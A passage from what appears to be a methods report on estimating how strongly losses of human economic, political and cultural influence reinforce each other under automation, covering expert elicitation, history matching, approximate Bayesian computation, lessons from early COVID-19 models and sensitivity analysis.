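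The way the earlier model uses the survey answers is open to criticism. Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2025), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, point out that the experts gave factors that multiply a probability, whereas the model adds a term to a physical state. They built a model in which each system is either healthy or degraded, and the systems linked to it raise or lower its chance of collapse. Interactions still mostly increased the risk, which is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on how the survey answers are translated into a model. Researchers still dispute whether the loss of West Antarctic ice would weaken or protect the Atlantic circulation.

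A larger problem is that so much work relies on one survey. Lam and Majszak (2022) note that papers on interacting tipping points very often cite the same few elicitations. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales*, a review of what satellites can contribute, calls the elicitation behind the cascade models dated. Several models may therefore agree because they are based on the opinions that the same few dozen people gave in 2005 and 2006. Modellers would probably rely on a first survey of couplings between economy, state and culture in the same way, because they would have nothing else to cite.

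### Filling in a whole matrix

The three-domain model has only six couplings, but a more detailed one could have hundreds. Cross-impact analysis is a quick way to elicit them. Experts choose factors, give each a few possible outcomes, and score how strongly each outcome of one factor favours or hinders each outcome of another, often from −3 to +3. A combination of outcomes is consistent if each factor's outcome is the one that receives the highest total score from the others in the combination. Suppose a lost economy scores +2 for a lost state, an intact culture scores +1 for an intact state, and all other scores are zero. A future with a lost economy, an intact culture and an intact state is then inconsistent, because a lost state would score 2 and an intact state only 1.

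Cross-impact analysis can show which futures are internally consistent. A matrix of reinforcing scores, for example, can have two consistent futures, one with human influence intact everywhere and one with it lost everywhere. But the scores have no units. Doubling all of them leaves the same futures consistent, whereas doubling every g from 0.3 to 0.6 turns a lasting loss of 12.5% into a total one. The method can therefore help a modeller decide which couplings to include, but it can't establish whether the loop gain is above 1.

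Even a modest matrix takes a panel a long time to score. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, instead used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to study Germany's energy transition. The model simulated five experts, on subjects from regulation to public behaviour, and was told to argue and not to agree too soon. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations to 2050, with wider random variation where confidence was low. The transcripts exceed 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the argument behind any score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop.

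The five simulated experts are all the same model, however, so their agreement is weak evidence. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would be worth about 1.1 independent experts. Ross and Ross mention using several different models, but these would have been trained on much of the same text, including the papers that argue gradual disempowerment is a risk. Calibration questions would work on simulated experts too, as long as the answers appeared after the models' training ended.

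### How well have experts predicted unprecedented events?

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions about COVID-19 for the end of the year. Each person gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value, so about three of the four should have contained it, but the experts averaged only 1.8. The experts did better than the public, even the most numerate quarter of it, but as a group they substantially underestimated the pandemic.

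Forecasts of AI have erred in the same direction, by underestimating its progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The specialists gave a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. The two groups also disagreed about the long run, with median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the settled questions and how worried they were about the distant future, so the short-run results don't show which group to believe about extinction risk.

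The institute has since set up a standing panel on AI with several hundred experts. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That forecast is about AI's direct effect on the economy and can be checked in a few years, whereas a forecast of how the state responds when most people have no work can't be checked until it is too late to be useful.

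In both cases, most of the experts were wrong in the same direction. Adding more experts to a panel doesn't remove an error they share, and performance weights help only if somebody on the panel avoided it. A whole panel of economists might share the assumptions that Kulveit lists, such as secure property rights, without noticing.

### Does the skill carry over?

The classical model assumes that people who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect this when the two sets of questions involve different kinds of task. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Estimating a coupling means judging how one thing affects another, so choosing experts by their forecasts of unemployment or AI benchmarks could favour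 the wrong people.

Calibration questions about effects would be a closer match. Before researchers publish a study of plant closures, for example, an analyst could ask the panel how much turnout will differ between towns that lost a factory and towns that didn't. A few dozen such questions would show who can judge the size of a political response to an economic loss. But the questions would concern societies that need workers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an expert could judge such effects under full automation.

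A panel could still provide limits, as Kriegler's did. Even if the experts disagreed about everything else, agreement that g is at least 0.2 would imply a lasting loss of at least 8% in the symmetric model. To rule out total loss, they would have to agree on an upper limit for g below 0.475.

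## How can a simulation be fitted to patterns when there is no time series to match?

Another way to limit g is to reject every value that makes the model contradict known facts. A few rough facts, called patterns, may be enough for this, even without a yearly record of human influence. One pattern might be that people lost about 5% of their influence in ten years, and another that democracies usually recover from recessions.

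### History matching

In the oil industry, history matching means adjusting a model of a reservoir until it reproduces the field's past production. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, describe a broader version from Durham University, which looks for every acceptable match instead of just one:

1. Choose a wide range for each parameter and run the model at points spread across it.
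2. Use these runs to build an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in that predicts the model's output at untried values and estimates its own error.
3. Give each untried value an implausibility score.
4. Discard every value that scores above about 3.
5. Run the model again in the remaining space, build a more accurate emulator there, and repeat until the emulator's error is small compared with the other errors or no values are left.

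The implausibility of a parameter value θ is

I(θ) = |z − E(θ)| / √(V_emulator + V_model + V_data)

where z is the observation and E(θ) is the emulator's prediction. The three V terms are the variances of the emulator's error, the model's own error and the measurement error. The model's own error, or model discrepancy, is how far the model would miss reality even with the best possible parameter values. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, take the cut-off from a general rule: if a distribution has a single peak, at least 95% of it lies within three standard deviations of the mean. A good value will therefore rarely fail.

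When a simulation has several outputs, a parameter value usually has to pass on all of them. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026), which applies history matching to particle physics, notes that a value rejected on one output stays rejected when others are added. A modeller can therefore start with the easiest patterns and add harder ones later.

### The method on the three-domain model

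Suppose researchers observe a ten-year loss of 5%, with a measurement error of 0.2 percentage points and a model error of 0.27 points. The combined error is about a third of a point, so a score of 3 corresponds to a miss of 1 point, and the modeller accepts any loss between 4% and 6%. In the symmetric model with r = 0.1 and s = 0.005, the loss after ten years is

0.05 × (1 − e^−(1−2g)) / (1 − 2g)

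This gives 4% when g is about 0.27, exactly 5% when g is at its critical value of 0.5, and 6% when g is about 0.68. The lasting loss could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

This model runs fast enough not to need an emulator, but an example with one illustrates why the method works in rounds. If the modeller has run the model only at g = 0, 0.5 and 1, an emulator might predict a loss of 4.0% at g = 0.25, with an error of 0.3 percentage points. The resulting score of 2.2 is too low to rule out that value of g. After more runs nearby, the emulator predicts 3.94% with almost no error, and the score rises to 3.2, which is high enough to rule it out.

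The result depends heavily on the assumed model error:

| Model's own error | Ten-year loss accepted | Values of g that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% to 5.6% | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| 0.27 points | 4% to 6% | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| 0.54 points | 3.3% to 6.7% | 0.04 to 0.78 |

The *Discussion* in the guide to mogp-emulator, a software package, recommends asking experts to estimate the size of this error when there are few observations. The estimate should start large, because a modeller can reduce it later but can't increase it without starting again. Earlier rounds will already have discarded values that a larger error would have kept.

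### Approximate Bayesian computation

History matching lists the values that remain but doesn't say how likely each one is. Approximate Bayesian computation does, in a similarly simple way:

1. Draw a value from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the modeller believed beforehand.
2. Run the model with it.
3. Reduce the output to a few summaries, such as an average or a rate of change.
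4. Keep the value if the summaries are close enough to those of the real data.
5. Repeat until there are enough kept values to show their distribution.

If the modeller treats every g between 0 and 1 as equally likely and keeps only the draws that give a ten-year loss of 4% to 6%, about 41% of the draws remain. Of these, 43% are at or above 0.5, which implies a 43% chance that losses never settle. With a prior that runs only from 0 to 0.6, that chance falls to 30%, even though the data are the same.

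Andrianakis and colleagues think that a complex model is often too inaccurate to justify such detailed probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer history matching for couplings, at least at first. Anyone who later wants probabilities can calculate them within the surviving region, which is much smaller than the full parameter space.

### Several weak patterns at once

Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, drew a general strategy from ecology for models that simulate many individuals. The modeller lists patterns seen at different scales or in different parts of the system, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. Each pattern can be weak. If a fifth of the parameter values reproduce each of three independent patterns, only 0.8% reproduce all three, but if the patterns largely overlap, nearly a fifth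 still do. The modeller can also use the patterns to compare different rules, such as a linear and a nonlinear coupling.

A second pattern from another domain could narrow the range for g. Suppose a wave of factory closures suddenly takes away another 10 points of people's economic influence. Five years later, people have lost between 1 and 1.5 points more political influence than they would have otherwise. The model's figure for this extra loss is

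(10/3) × (e^−0.5(1−2g) − e^−0.5(1+g))

or 0.9 points at g = 0.27, 1.8 at 0.5 and 2.6 at 0.68. Only values between about 0.30 and 0.44 fit both patterns. The lasting loss is then roughly 13% to 40%, and total loss is no longer possible.

This requires measuring the political response to within a quarter of a point. If researchers know only that it was between 0.5 and 2.5 points, the second pattern excludes almost nothing. They also need to know the restoring rate, because a society with a restoring rate of 0.03 and a coupling of 0.025 per year, which makes g 0.83, fits both patterns too, and its people eventually lose everything. To exclude that society, researchers would need a third pattern, about how quickly people recover lost influence.

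### Galaxies and HIV

Vernon and colleagues applied history matching to Galform, a simulation of how galaxies form. It has 17 uncertain inputs, and one run takes about 20 hours. They compared its output with the observed numbers of galaxies at each level of brightness. None of the first 993 runs was acceptable. The share of the parameter space not yet ruled out fell from 14.9% after the first round to 0.039% at the end. In the last batch of 2,000 runs, 306 passed a stricter cut-off of 2.5. These matched the observations better than any runs the cosmologists had found before.

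Individual parameters can remain poorly known even when the surviving volume is small. In 17 dimensions, cutting every range to 63% of its original width leaves 0.039% of the volume. The cosmologists were surprised at how far the surviving region still stretched in some directions, much as one would expect from a sloppy model.

Andrianakis and colleagues matched a simulation of HIV in Uganda, with 22 inputs, to 18 facts about a group of villages, including infection rates in three different years and how many people had more than one partner. A single run took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. Emulators cut the first round of scoring from an estimated time of about 1,000 years to less than five minutes on a computer cluster. After nine rounds, a hundred-billionth of the original input space was left, and 65% of the runs there fitted all 18 facts. Yet the data did not narrow the ranges of nine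 inputs at all. In a follow-up, *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016) also emulated how much the output varied between runs with the same inputs, and needed 43% fewer simulations.

### Simulated economies

A model of human influence would more closely resemble agent-based models, which simulate individual households, firms or traders. In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) generated data from models with known parameters and checked which methods could recover those parameters. A Bayesian method that Grazzini and colleagues published in 2017 did best in nearly all the tests on simple models. It estimates how likely the simulation is to produce the values in the real data.

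Platt then tried the method on a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. With four of them unknown, the estimates were reasonably close. With 19 unknown, 11 estimates were off by at most 15% of the range he had searched, but five were off by more than 35%. The housing model had produced the data, so its structure was exactly right. With real data, errors in the model would be an added difficulty. Platt thinks using more than one of the model's outputs could improve the results.

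The method of Grazzini and colleagues treats observations as independent fluctuations around a stable level, which would poorly describe a society undergoing automation. It can also take hundreds of thousands of simulation runs. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, instead trained neural networks on simulated examples to estimate the probable parameters directly from a time series. On a model of traders in a financial market, the networks needed 10,000 runs and were generally more accurate than the older method with 150,000. On a model of three prices moving together, they did better with 1,000 runs than the older method with a million.

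In one version of the trader model, networks that learned their own summaries came much closer to the right answer, but those that used hand-picked summaries, such as the average and the variance, did no better than the older method. A modeller who has to choose a few summaries of "human influence" by hand faces the same risk.

Researchers have since worked on training these networks with less computing and on applying them to other economies, including a simulated labour market in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026). *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts a network trained under one economic regime to another, using a limited number of new runs. This could save a lot of computing in a model whose rules change as automation spreads, but the new runs would still depend on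 the modeller's assumptions about the new regime. Neural estimators can also give wrong estimates with high confidence if real data look unlike anything in the training runs, according to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

### Patterns for an automated society

One candidate pattern is industrialisation, when machines took over much of the textile work and, over the following century, most men in Western Europe gained the vote. The three-domain model can't reproduce this with any g, because a positive direct push and positive couplings never produce a gain in influence, so history matching would discard every value. Andrianakis and colleagues count this as an advantage, since many other methods return a best fit even when it is bad. The modeller would learn that something is missing, perhaps the new tasks that kept people in demand. But under full automation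 machines could do the new tasks too, so a model that included them might fit the past without being any more reliable about the future.

The stability of present democracies narrows g more than any other pattern. If losses shared by all three domains have typically halved within 20 years, the net repair r(1 − 2g) must be at least about 0.035 per year, so g can't be above 0.33. Combined with the ten-year loss of 4% to 6%, this limits g to between 0.27 and 0.33, and the lasting loss to between 11% and 14%. However, today's democracies are the ones that survived, so they may make recovery look easier than it is. Strikes, elections and taxes on wages also helped them recover, and full automation would weaken at least the strikes and the taxes. This pattern is therefore one of the least likely to hold.

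The speed at which firms adopted past technologies, such as electric motors or computers, is weak evidence about the couplings but could help to estimate the direct push, s. An error of a fifth in s is enough to move the whole range of implied values of g from one side of the critical value to the other. If s is 0.006 instead of 0.005, a ten-year loss of 4% to 6% implies a g between 0.06 and 0.50. If s is 0.004, the same loss implies a g between 0.50 and 0.88.

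### When the model itself is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can pass every test based on the past and still fail under full automation. Andrianakis and colleagues acknowledge that inputs that match historical data won't necessarily give good predictions. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, a 2020 paper on modelling the heart's electrical activity, recommends testing a model on data far from those used to fit it and as close as possible to its intended use. A modeller estimating couplings could fit the model to ordinary democracies and test it on oil states, whose governments depend less on their citizens' work. This would be a harder test than predicting one more democracy, though oil states are still a long way from full automation.

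In *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), the statistician Tony O'Hagan gives an example in which more data make a wrong estimate look much more certain. A machine turns effort x into work. Without friction it would produce 0.65x, but friction reduces this to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Someone who doesn't know about the friction fits a straight line, using efforts between 2 and 6. With 11 measurements, the estimated efficiency is 0.533, with a standard error of 0.023. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.528, still well below the true 0.65, but the standard error falls to 0.007.

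Conflicting estimates from different parts of the data are a warning sign, and *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes them as a common result of ignoring a model's errors. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan's estimate is 0.571. If one decade of data gave a g of 0.2 and the next gave 0.4, the modeller should suspect the equations before concluding that the coupling had doubled.

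A coupling estimated from small losses can mislead in the same way. If the true feedback follows the bent curve described earlier and society has settled at a loss of about 7%, the linear model fits perfectly with a g of about 0.15. Each further year near that loss then looks like more evidence for the linear model, which leaves out the second stable state.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a flexible correction to the model and learning it from the data along with the parameters. For the simple machine, with measurements at efforts up to 4, the correction makes predictions at an effort of 1.5 accurate, and more data improve them. The estimate of efficiency becomes appropriately less certain, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. At an effort of 6, more data don't help, because none of them show how friction behaves there. The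 correction can make any efficiency fit the data perfectly, so even unlimited data from the same range would not reveal the true one.

A correction to a model helps beyond the data only if the modeller already knows something about how the model fails. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered a machine's true efficiency only when they gave the correction a realistic form, which was zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort rose. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, use outside information, such as written text, to correct a faulty simulator, and prove that how much the information reveals about the fault limits the possible improvement.

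For human influence, the correction would have to describe how the couplings and the restoring rate change as machines take over the remaining work. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Jedlička about whether the restoring rate would fall or rise, so even the sign of the correction is in dispute.

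## What did the first COVID-19 models show about fitting during an unprecedented shock?

In the spring of 2020, epidemiologists also had to guess how people would react to losses. They had weeks to calibrate models of a virus that nobody had known about a few months earlier. They soon learned how wrong they were, but nobody modelling full automation can get such quick feedback.

### The SIR model

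Many of the first models extended the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. If s is the susceptible fraction and y the infectious fraction,

ds/dt = −βsy

dy/dt = βsy − σy

where β is the rate at which one infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and 1/σ is how long a person stays infectious on average. The reproduction number, R₀ = β/σ, is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Like the relative coupling, it divides a rate of spread by a rate of recovery, and like the loop gain, it has a critical value of 1. The SIR model also has a brake that the linear three-domain model lacks, since the virus eventually runs out of people to infect. If people mix at random and R₀ is 2.4, the epidemic ends after infecting 88% of them.

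### Report 9

The best-known early projections came from Imperial College London. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, published on 16 March, adapted a simulation of individual people in households, schools and workplaces. Their inputs came from three kinds of source:

| Source | Examples of what it supplied |
|---|---|
| Influenza research | The structure of the simulation, and twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere, to match infection rates among children in past flu pandemics |
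| Early COVID-19 data, mainly from China | An R₀ of 2.4, from the epidemic's growth in Wuhan, and a death rate of 0.9% of infections |
| Judgement | Half of critical-care patients die, 70% of people with symptoms isolate, and half of affected households obey a quarantine |

Some of the Chinese data were limited. Imperial College London reported that the estimated time from first symptoms to death was based on 24 deaths in Hubei province.

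Ferguson and colleagues' simulation gave about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour, a case they called unlikely. That case never occurred, so the actual death tolls can't show whether the figures were accurate, though people often read the figures as failed forecasts because fewer people died. The team also projected about 250,000 deaths in Britain with three months of isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s, and concluded that hospitals would still be overwhelmed.

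Their results for different policies show how much depended on behaviour. Varying R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 moved the British total without controls from 410,000 to 550,000. At an R₀ of 2.4, the strictest set of measures, switched on early, cut it from 510,000 to 8,700 over two years. The death rate mattered too. Its 95% interval ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, which by simple scaling puts the total without controls anywhere between about 230,000 and 790,000. (Researchers later varied the inputs to Imperial's code systematically to find out which ones drove its results.)

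An adaptation of the Imperial model to Sweden is harder to defend, because it assumed the policy Sweden was actually following. According to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, the adaptation projected a median of 96,000 deaths, with demand for intensive care peaking in May at more than 40 times capacity. Fewer than 5,000 people had died by 18 June, and at least 20% of intensive-care capacity was unused at the peak.

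### The same deaths, a different epidemic

Ten days after Report 9, a group at Oxford published a very different account of the British epidemic. Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need*, fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of deaths in the United Kingdom. They calculated cumulative deaths as

deaths on day t = N × ρ × θ × (fraction infected by day t − 17)

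where N is the population, ρ is the share of people at risk of severe disease, θ is the chance that such a person dies once infected, and 17 days is the average time from infection to death. They took θ to be about 14%. If ρ was 1%, the model implied that 36% to 40% of the country had already caught the virus by 19 March, depending on R₀. If ρ was 0.1%, the figure was 68%. All three versions closely matched the reported deaths.

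The deaths could not show which account was right because they depend on ρ multiplied by the number of infections. Dividing ρ by ten and multiplying early infections by ten gives the same death curve, and starting the epidemic about six days earlier in the model produces the extra infections. The accounts differ only once the virus begins to run out of people to infect, and that difference would not appear in the deaths until 17 days later.

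In an invented example, a country of 67 million people has just recorded its hundredth death. The table shows how many people must have caught the virus at least 17 days before that death, and how many would eventually die without any controls.

| Assumption | Deaths per infection | Infections 17 days earlier | Eventual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial | 0.9% | 11,000 | about 500,000 |
| Oxford, 1% at risk | 0.14% | 71,000 | about 80,000 |
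| Oxford, 0.1% at risk | 0.014% | 714,000 | about 8,000 |

The same hundred deaths are therefore consistent with infection totals that differ by a factor of about 60. The University of Oxford (2020) described the result fairly, saying that a small at-risk group and many infections explained the deaths as well as a larger group and few infections. The paper's summary went further and suggested that both Britain and Italy had already developed significant immunity. That conclusion depended on the values chosen for ρ, the only biological parameter in the paper's table of inputs with no supporting study cited.

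Reported cases had the same weakness as deaths. *From apparent to true* describes work by Roda and colleagues, who fitted confirmed cases in Wuhan with the SIR model and with SEIR, a variant that adds a stage in which people have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Many combinations of the transmission rate and the share of infections that doctors had confirmed fitted equally well but led to significantly different predictions. Roda and colleagues used a Bayesian method to get more reliable uncertainty intervals, but such a method can't supply information that the case counts don't contain.

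The choice between SIR and SEIR also matters. *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* had already explained that early growth alone does not determine R₀, even when researchers roughly know how long each stage of a disease lasts. Suppose cases double every five days and people are infectious for 4.5 days. The SIR model gives an R₀ of 1.6, while an SEIR model with a five-day delay before people become infectious gives 2.7. Without controls, the epidemic would infect about 65% of the population in the SIR model and 92% in the SEIR model.

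### Fitting the curve directly

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, at first avoided these parameters by not modelling infection. It assumed that cumulative deaths in each place follow an S-shaped curve, which means that daily deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve. Three numbers define the S-shaped curve: its final height, its steepness and the date of its midpoint. Few places had passed their peak by late March, so IHME relied heavily on data from Wuhan to estimate how distancing would change the curve elsewhere.

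In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that the model had no epidemiological basis. Different bell curves can fit the same early data and imply different death tolls, and the model assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere and stay in force. They also objected that its projections were volatile. The projection for New York rose from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 three days later and 32,132 by 4 May. The lower limit of the May projection, 29,248, was above the upper limits of both March projections.

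| Date in 2020 | Projected US deaths through July or early August | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| April | 60,000 | |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 |

According to IHME (2020), 158,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by 6 August. IHME's April forecast was therefore 62% too low, and reported deaths had already passed it by early May. The forecast was too low partly because IHME had assumed that states would keep their restrictions, and many didn't. But the model's short-term forecasts were also poor. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) found that actual deaths fell outside its 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states. Its coverage improved in April because IHME widened the intervals.

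### The missing feedback

Contact rates change during an epidemic because people stay at home when they hear that others are dying and go out again when the danger seems to have passed. Ferguson and colleagues expected such spontaneous changes but left them out of their scenario without controls. The IHME curve did not separate any effect of people's own caution from the effect of government orders. Dyer noted in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news report, that Americans had become more mobile even before states officially eased their restrictions.

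A simple way to add the feedback is to let the reproduction number fall as daily deaths d rise:

R = R₀ / (1 + d/d*)

where d* is the number of daily deaths at which people halve their contacts. If R₀ is 2.4 and d* is 1,000, R reaches 1 at 1,400 deaths a day, and the epidemic levels off there while most people are still susceptible. If d* is 10,000, it can climb to 14,000 a day. Yet when only ten people a day are dying, R is 2.38 in the first case and 2.40 in the second, a difference that no early data could reveal. (In reality, deaths lag behind infections, so people react late and the epidemic tends to come in waves.) Early data on human influence could likewise miss a restoring rate that rises only after large losses.

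IHME added a transmission model and data on people's movements on 4 May. A version from that August, described in slides for the National Academies (2020), estimated how the transmission rate had varied with mobility, mask use, testing and other factors. It forecast those factors and used the result to predict infections and then deaths.

The projection of 4 May was 15% too low, but the true number fell inside its range. This error was much smaller than April's 62%, but IHME had changed several things at once and had several more weeks of death data, so the improvement doesn't measure the value of the feedback. According to Marchant and colleagues, the coverage of the intervals got worse again after the May revision.

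Later comparisons don't isolate the effect of including behaviour either. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models, only seven of which explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Models with extra data, such as mobility, were not reliably more accurate. A companion study of case numbers, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), lists three models that assumed changing behaviour, of which only one beat a simple baseline at both state and national level. But these forecasts looked at most four weeks ahead, and a feedback that takes weeks to build up should matter more over several months. The case for including behaviour therefore rests more on the failure of long projections that left it out than on any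 measured gain in accuracy.

### What settled the dispute

Deaths alone eventually ruled out the most extreme version of the Oxford model. If 0.1% of people were at risk and 14% of those died, the virus could kill at most about 9,400 people in the United Kingdom, even if everyone was infected. By early May, the low end of IHME's projected range for British deaths through the summer was 29,657. The version with 1% at risk allowed up to about 94,000 deaths, so it could not yet be ruled out this way.

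Data on critical care pointed to the same conclusion. *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* used British critical care admissions to estimate 527,000 infections between 16 February and 23 March, or less than 1% of the population. But this estimate also relied on an assumption about how often infections become severe, which was the point in dispute.

Lourenço and colleagues had urged antibody surveys, which measure past infections directly. Over the following months, surveys found that a large majority of people had never caught the virus, even in badly affected countries. The surveys missed some infections because some patients produce few antibodies or soon lose them, but the Oxford scenarios could be right only if the surveys had missed most infections. By August, IHME was comparing its estimates of infections with antibody results from New York and three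 Spanish regions. Scientists thus resolved the dispute in a few months, with a test they already knew how to develop.

Death counts also needed correcting. Jewell and colleagues noted that Italy counted only deaths in hospital, and that the rise in deaths in Bergamo was several times the official COVID-19 toll. Statisticians turned to excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the usual level. It doesn't depend on testing, but it also includes people who died of other conditions because they got treatment too late.

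### The record of the Forecast Hub

Early forecasts were poor even over short periods. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York from late March to early June and found that only 10.2% of them came within 10% of the true number.

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week and combined them into an ensemble, roughly an average of them. Cramer and colleagues scored the Hub's forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks against a baseline that repeated the latest weekly figure. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and the best single model had 37% less, while nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was rarely the best forecast for a given state and week, but it ranked in the top half more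 than three-quarters of the time, which no single model did.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times those at one week, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise again.

Combining the models did not remove the errors they shared. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Case forecasts were worse. Lopez and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true number less than half the time while three large waves were growing. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

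Most models were also hard to check. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reviewed 386 models but could evaluate only seven, because the others did not meet its criteria, such as covering at least five countries or having dated copies of old forecasts.

### How far the comparison goes

Epidemiologists had about a century of theory to draw on. They could count deaths, however imperfectly, and compare a forecast with the outcome within weeks. Someone estimating couplings under full automation has no equation as well tested as the SIR model, no agreed unit of influence and perhaps decades to wait for the outcome, so the accuracy of the later COVID-19 forecasts does not suggest that estimates of couplings will be similarly accurate. Even those forecasts became much less accurate over a few weeks, which is a reason to distrust any single forecast that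 runs for decades.

The Oxford result exposed a problem that can arise in any subject, including the estimation of couplings. A modeller who has fitted a coupling to early losses can search for the most different value that fits equally well, and publish both. To choose between them, the modeller needs the equivalent of an antibody survey, a measurement of something that the visible losses reflect only indirectly and late. One candidate is a test of how many decisions a ministry or company could still make if its AI systems were switched off. This would detect dependence before officials had visibly lost control, though nobody knows how closely that dependence tracks human influence.

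An ensemble of models would be less useful for gradual disempowerment than it was for COVID-19. Averaging models, like averaging experts, doesn't remove errors they share. The Hub could at least find such errors by scoring every model each week, but for models of gradual disempowerment there would be no weekly outcomes to score them against.

Projections that left out people's behavioural response greatly overstated what happened in Sweden, which gives some support to Jedlička's view that people will resist as losses mount. But people in 2020 saw the death toll every day and could lower their own risk by staying at home. Nobody publishes a daily count of lost influence, and a worker replaced by a machine can't win back bargaining power alone. The pandemic is a good reason to include a human response in the model, but it is little help in estimating how strong that response would be.

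## Which uncertain parameters drive a model's result?

A modeller who can't estimate how strongly people would respond can still find out how much that uncertainty affects the model's result. Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in the result among the model's uncertain inputs. Researchers can use it to decide which quantity to measure first, a use that *The future of sensitivity analysis* calls "data worth assessment".

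### Changing one input at a time

The obvious method is to change one input and hold the rest at their usual values. This works if the effects of the inputs add up, but in the three-domain model they don't. When the domains are alike, the lasting loss is

L = u / (1 − 2g)

where g is the relative coupling and u = s/r is the loss from the direct push alone. Suppose u is 2% and there is no coupling, so the loss is 2%. Raising u to 8% adds 6 percentage points, and raising g to 0.45 instead adds 18. Someone who added these effects would expect a loss of 26% if both inputs rose, but it would be 80%. The other 54 points come from the interaction, because a strong coupling multiplies a larger push.

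Changing one input at a time also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) illustrates this with a cube that represents the possible combinations of three inputs. Starting from the centre, the method stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which takes up about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25%. The full three-domain model has twelve inputs (six couplings, three pushes and three restoring rates), so the share is about 0.03%. Losses are most likely to run away in the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

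### Morris screening

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs across their whole ranges. A cheap version, which Max Morris published in 1991, still changes one input at a time but does so from many random starting points. For a model f with inputs x, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the elementary effect of input i is

E_i = [f(x with x_i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The modeller calculates the effect of changing an input from each of r starting points. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, shows how much the input matters, and the standard deviation shows whether the effect depends on the starting point. With the push u at 5%, raising the coupling g from 0 to 0.1 adds 1.25 points to the lasting loss, while raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 adds 33. With u at 8%, the second increase adds 53. The coupling's effect would therefore have a large standard deviation, but the modeller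 couldn't tell from that alone whether the cause was a curved response or an interaction with the push.

Morris screening takes r(d + 1) model runs, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of repetitions. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) cites advice to set r between 4 and 10, and applies the method to a simple model of a river flooding past a dyke. With eight inputs and r = 5, 45 runs were enough to show that three inputs, including the river's width, had too little effect to be worth modelling.

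### Sobol indices

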